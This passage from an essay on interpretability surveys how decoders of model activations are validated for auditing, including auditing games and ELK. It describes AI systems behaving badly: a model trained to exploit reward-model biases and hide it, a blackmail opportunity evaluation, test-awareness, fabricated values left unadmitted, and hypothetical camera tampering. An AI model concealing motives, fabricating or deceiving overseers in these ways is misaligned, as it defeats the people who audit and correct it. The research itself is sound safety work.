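Tests in this field often exchange parts of activations between two inputs, much as the Dallas experiment used features from the Oakland sentence. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as finding the state that a city is in. They run the network on one input, replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds that step's result with its value from another input, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The part can be a group of neurons, or researchers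 can define it with an alignment map, which rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers. They exchange some of these numbers, then apply the map in reverse to turn the list back into an ordinary activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, some map makes any algorithm for the task fit any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

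- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can identify the input from its activation, calculate the result of the hidden step and put that result in the chosen place. After the exchange, the map only has to supply an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. Such a map is close to Block's look-up table.

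Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. Their task used sentences in which Kristi gives a mango to someone, and the model had to supply the name "Juana". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task almost perfectly matched untrained language models, which had random weights and could not do the task. These models had not learned the algorithm, so the match must have come from the map.

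Some restrictions make the test informative again. The most common is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activation but not compute much. On the mango task, linear maps approached a perfect match only once the model had finished training. This restriction assumes that the network stores the information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. Another option is to test the map on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that its accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in its training. A third is to report the map's complexity along with its accuracy, but the researchers know of no principled way to weigh one against the other.

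An NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor are far more flexible than a linear map, but the proof is about maps chosen because they pass the intervention test. Nobody trained the reconstructor to make the model rhyme with "mouse", so the rhyme edit could have failed. Future decoders may be trained on interventions, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would like them to learn to predict the results of experiments on activations. Such a decoder would need to be tested on kinds of intervention it had not seen in training.

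Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many explanations may not matter if each one predicts what the network does and lets people control it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but less so for an auditor who wants to know whether the model meant to deceive. The auditor may not need a unique explanation either, if all the explanations that pass these tests lead to the same answer about deception.

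### Three conditions for accepting a rendering

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for accepting a rendering as an explanation, which they call independence, reference and stakes.

An independent check must be able to refute the rendering, and it must be one that the verbaliser's training could not have adapted to. The reconstruction score doesn't qualify, because the verbaliser was trained to improve it. Editing a rendering and steering the model with the resulting difference in reconstructions is a more independent check, although it still uses the reconstructor. If the verbaliser and reconstructor had used "mouse" as a private code for something else, the reconstruction could have been excellent, but the model would probably not have rhymed with "mouse" when steered. Šekrst and Geld recommend this method for characterising claims in general, and they would mark a claim as unverified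 if editing it doesn't change the reconstruction.

They also argue that independent checks are missing where auditors most need them, because nobody knows the true beliefs or goals of a model in use. This is too pessimistic, since a check needs only a prediction that could fail. For the script with the false "No_macro_used" flag, researchers could tell the model that nobody will grade its work. If the model included the flag to mislead a grader, it should then do so less often, whereas a careless model should include it as often as before. The test is imperfect because the model might not believe the researchers.

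A claim should get credit only for correct predictions on which it differs from its rivals. Šekrst and Geld would give credit in proportion to all of a claim's correct predictions, but rival claims usually share most of their predictions. Under their rule, the belief and format readings would both get full credit from the first two rows of the table.

Reference requires the rendering to be about the state, not merely caused by it. Smoke is caused by fire, but it can't be false the way the sentence "There is a fire" can. A verbaliser's sentence also has causes other than the state, such as the verbaliser's fixed prompt and the summaries it learned from, and the disjunction problem applies to the sentence too. Šekrst and Geld say that only an independent check can confirm that a characterising claim meets the reference condition, so reference adds little to independence as a test.

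Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt criteria from earlier work that are easier to apply. They say that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information, and if an intervention can make the state misrepresent the property. The evidence on suspicion of tests partly meets these criteria. The renderings differ between tests and ordinary use, and on three evaluations, steering the model away from the idea of testing also made it write less often that it suspected a test. To meet the third criterion, researchers would have to intervene to make the model mistake an ordinary user for an examiner. Even a state that met all three criteria might represent that a prompt is artificial rather than that it is a test, so researchers first need prompts that separate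 the two properties.

The stakes condition requires stronger evidence when acting on a wrong explanation would do more harm. For exploratory work, Šekrst and Geld ask only for a published error rate and separate lists of claims, both of which they recommend for all current NLAs. They want a characterising claim to pass an intervention test before it enters an audit's record.

This leaves out the harm of ignoring a true warning. Munigety imagines a monitor for a customer-service assistant and assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. If *p* is the probability that a warning is correct, acting on it is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 0.42(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.8%. By the same reasoning, an unverified rendering that mentions deception may justify investigating a model, even if it is far too weak to establish that the model deceived anyone.

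Showing that a model did not suspect a test requires much better evidence, because a rendering can leave out something the model has written. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 wrote about suspecting a test more often than the NLA measure detected suspicion. Part of the gap arises because the measure sampled only fifty positions from a long response, but renderings of positions right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either.

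## Testing decoders where the answer is known

An auditor who reads a rendering about a hidden motive usually has nothing to compare it with. Researchers can get around this by giving a model a motive or secret of their own choosing and checking whether a decoder reports it. If it does, they have some reason to trust the decoder on models whose contents nobody knows. The argument runs as follows:

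1. When researchers know what a state contains, the decoder reports it correctly at a certain rate.
2. The states that auditors want to read are like the known ones in every way that affects the decoder's accuracy.
3. So the decoder is right about those states at roughly the same rate.

Experiments can establish the first premise, but the second is weaker. A battery factory can test a random sample of its batteries and draw conclusions about the rest. Planted motives are not a random sample of the motives that models pick up by accident, because researchers choose them. Researchers also often describe these motives in plain English during training, and may know where in the network to look.

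### An auditing game

The model that exploited errors in its grading system was the target in a test like this, called an auditing game. Researchers first trained it, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models (systems that score a model's answers during training) supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Listing the model's odd habits is not enough to win, because an auditor has to discover that the model knows these habits exploit errors in reward models.

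Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the model's training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's renderings across the response, and found some that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits.

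Most audits still failed. If audits were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 72% to 80%. In the game, a grader who knows the answer can identify the correct report, but auditors of an ordinary model would have no grader to tell them which, if any, of their ten conflicting reports was right. The agents also audited only a model that had the motive, so the results don't show how often an NLA would lead them to report a motive that a model doesn't have. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

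The NLA's renderings sometimes named the Oxford study, although the NLA's own training data did not include the documents. Because the NLA is a copy of the model under audit, this information could have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. An auditor who only wants to find the motive may not care about the source, but it matters for whether the rendering translates that activation. Researchers could test this by giving the same NLA activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents. If the renderings still named the study, the information would not be coming from the activations.

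The choice of layer also helped. NLAs for a later layer did not reveal the motive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier one because previous research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor who didn't already know which layer to use could easily have missed the motive.

### Secret words and confidence

Secret words allow many more trials than the auditing game. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp used Taboo models with twenty different secret words. Activation oracles had to name each model's word from its activations on a prompt such as "Hint me". The prompt never contains the word, so an oracle that only recovered the prompt's text and then guessed the word would be right at most one time in twenty.

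The researchers compared several ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, with 6,000 trials for each method and oracle. The best method was to have the oracle score all twenty candidate words and pick the most likely one. The last two columns show the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Correct in free text | Correct from the list | Confidence from list scores | Confidence the oracle states |
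|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.96 | 0.53 |

The oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave a confidence of "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong. In free text, most wrong answers were generic words like "secret" or "password". When the oracles chose from the list in those cases, they picked the right word a third to a half of the time, so their free-text answers had omitted information the oracles had extracted.

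These tests give the weak premise some support. Five words with known answers were enough to tune the measure of agreement among repeated free-text answers so that it worked about as well as possible on the other words. But the best tuning and the best layer differed between oracles. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 41% of the time when it read from a layer three-quarters of the way up the model, and 6% when it read from halfway. Findings from one secret word may carry over to another in the same model, but not to a different model.

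An auditor looking for a hidden objective has neither a list of candidates nor examples with known answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp consider this the hardest case and the most important for auditing. Making a list of possible objectives would help only if it included the true one, because the oracle picks something from the list even when the true one is missing. Without a list or examples, the better free-text measures still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one at least 66% of the time, which can help an auditor decide what to check first.

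### One decoder, several kinds of content

A decoder's success with one kind of content may not carry over to another, even for a single model. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve NLA training runs for Qwen3-8B through 500 steps each. All the test scores improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept improving at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of the training, but two other scores fell while reconstruction continued to improve.

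One of the falling scores was for identifying when someone wrote a book. The other was for maths problems that Qwen had to answer without written working. A judge checked whether the rendering just before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. This test is loose because Qwen may not have used the method mentioned.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the lost information was still in the activations but was little help in reconstructing them, so the limited space in the renderings went to other information. A team that used secret words to decide how long to train would then get an NLA that was worse at revealing how a model solved a problem.

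Another of their tests used dishonesty that nobody had planted. They gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that lacked information needed to complete them, and kept the cases where it reliably made up a value and did not admit it. A judge looked for renderings that described the value as fabricated, with phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without fabrication, about 1% of renderings met this standard. Although the value is certain to be made up in this test, Qwen may not have represented it as made up. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare versions of the NLA.

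Renderings from the start of the model's reply mentioned secret words far more often than renderings from elsewhere, but renderings from anywhere in a made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the fabrication. An auditor who had practised only on secret words might check only the start of the reply and miss a fabrication further on.

### Concepts injected into a model

Researchers can also put known content into a model's activations without retraining it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this to test whether Claude models can report on their own states, so the model acts as its own decoder. To get a vector for capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector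 to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly identified the injected concept about 20% of the time. For example, when Lindsey injected the vector for all-caps text, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. The models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%. A correct-sounding report therefore multiplies the odds that there was an injection by at least about 7, while a denial lowers them by only about a fifth.

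The test verifies only that the model noticed a thought and what the thought was about. Lindsey warns that the model may make up the rest of its report, such as a comment that the thought seems "overly intense".

Detecting an injection and identifying it also appear to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words like "apple". A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that such a model's description is correct.

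How a model reports an injection also depends on its training and its instructions. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, attribute most of the ability to report injections to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied injections in its answers while its internal states showed clear signs that it had detected them. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. A model may therefore fail a test only because researchers prompted it badly.

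Injected concepts may be a poor guide to natural ones, however. An injected vector is unrelated to the surrounding text, and the model may detect it for that reason. A motive acquired in training would probably fit in much better with the rest of the model's processing.

### The diamond and the camera

A more worrying decoder would get every known case right and fail only where nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after various sequences of actions, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere.

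The researchers propose adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the AI's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts what the AI represents into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Both output "yes" when the diamond is plainly safe and "no" when someone has plainly stolen it. If the AI tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect, the translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes". Training can't distinguish them because it includes only cases where people know the answer. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the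 simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

The weak premise would fail for a human simulator, which could be right in every known case and wrong in every case of undetectable tampering. Testing it on more cases that people can judge from the video would not reveal the problem. A verbaliser could have a similar fault, because the first stage of its training teaches it to write what a sensible reader of the text might be thinking.

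Planted secrets are a partial answer. A person who sees only the prompt "Hint me" can't know the secret word, so an oracle that simulated such a person could only guess. The oracles did much better than guessing, and their training did not include secret words, so they must have translated something from the activations. They might still simulate a reader on other questions. The test would also become less informative if developers trained many decoders and kept only those that did well on it, because some might do well for reasons that apply only to secret words.

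Requiring the decoder's answers to depend on the state would not solve the problem, because they could depend on the state without describing it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the AI's state changes. A reporter could get this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among situations a person would consider possible. Testing with secret words would expose such a reporter, since its random choices would rarely match the planted word.

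Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, so they reject a training method if they can find one plausible scenario in which it fails. They also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the AI has already worked out what is happening and the reporter may only need to put it into words. Their argument shows that success on known cases doesn't guarantee success on others, but it doesn't show that decoders usually fail on those other cases.

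### Training a model to stay readable

For some facts, researchers can avoid depending on the weak premise by training the model itself so that those facts stay readable. Dingeto does this with a method called RECAP. During training, simple linear classifiers read the model's activations at one layer and try to predict chosen facts. The training minimises

*L*<sub>text</sub> + *w* *L*<sub>facts</sub>,

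where *L*<sub>text</sub> is the model's usual error in predicting text, *L*<sub>facts</sub> is the classifiers' error, and *w* sets how much the second error counts. Dingeto then tests the model with new classifiers, because the original ones and the model could have adapted to each other.

With the template stories, the new classifiers could read every chosen fact that the activations could hold. New NLAs stated those facts correctly almost 100% of the time, and the private codes did not appear. Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, was a harder test. The facts for this model included whether particular words had occurred in the recent text. With RECAP, 44% to 46% of the words mentioned in the renderings had occurred, compared with about 6% without RECAP.

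The verbaliser seems to be the main limit in Pythia. When the new classifiers reported the same share of the words present as the verbaliser, about 80% of their reports were correct. An auditor checking for one of the chosen words would do better to use a classifier than to read the rendering.

The separate check was necessary. In one run with 512 chosen words, most of them rare, the original classifiers had a low error only because they always output "absent", and the new classifiers showed that the training had made nothing readable. Changing how the errors counted fixed this, but the model then became worse at predicting text. With 64 words, the decline in prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

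RECAP works only for the facts researchers choose. Words outside the chosen set were no easier to read than before, and even the chosen ones became unreadable within a few hundred steps of further training unless Dingeto kept the classifiers in place. A readable fact may also have no effect on what the model does, since replacing the activations at the chosen layer barely changed the model's behaviour.

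The method also needs correct answers during training, which nobody has for a model's plans unless researchers planted those plans. Training on planted plans would again leave open whether other plans are like them.

### Using a decoder beyond the known cases

Šekrst and Geld object that we know the right answer only for hidden objectives that were planted, which a model in ordinary use will not have. They compare a verbaliser with a person who says that cilantro tastes like soap. Nobody else can check this, but we believe it because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. A verbaliser has no such record, so our trust in it would have to build up gradually as we checked individual claims.

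Supporters of these tests can point out that scientists routinely calibrate instruments on known cases and use them on unknown ones. Researchers use radiocarbon dating, for example, on objects whose age no one recorded. When they compared its dates with tree rings of known age, they found errors of several centuries in older wood, mainly because the amount of carbon-14 in the air had changed, and they corrected the scale. For samples older than the tree rings, they calibrate against other records, such as cave deposits.

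Success on known cases is weaker evidence for decoders than for radiocarbon dating. Physics explains why radiocarbon dating works and when it should fail, but no comparable theory explains how a verbaliser gets from an activation to a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation. Selection may also make the unknown cases harder than the known ones, in a way that doesn't apply to old wood. If developers remove the bad motives that their tests can detect, the ones that remain will tend to be hard to detect.

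NLAs have had mixed results in tests that go beyond their training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took NLAs that had been trained only on single activations and gave them combined ones, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, the renderings named the expected word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time. NLAs also worked on lightly retrained versions of their original models, and reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest of the four. They were less successful at detecting emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. They did better at this than a method that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best methods for comparing two models.

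Blasi Núñez and colleagues also measure how far retraining has moved a model's activations. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the usual difference in activations between two neutral prompts. Auditors who have the original model can calculate this without knowing what the retrained model has learned. A high value would suggest that the model is unlike those on which the decoder was tested. A low value would offer only limited reassurance, because even a small change in activations could matter a great deal.

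Researchers could also test the weak premise by planting the same motive in three models in different ways. One model could read documents that describe the motive, another could learn from example answers, and the third could learn only from rewards. The researchers would use two of the models to choose the layer, the questions and the standard for a positive result, then try the decoder on the third. A large drop in accuracy would show that they should trust the decoder much less on motives of unknown origin. The test should also include models with no planted motive, to measure how often the decoder reports one that isn't there.
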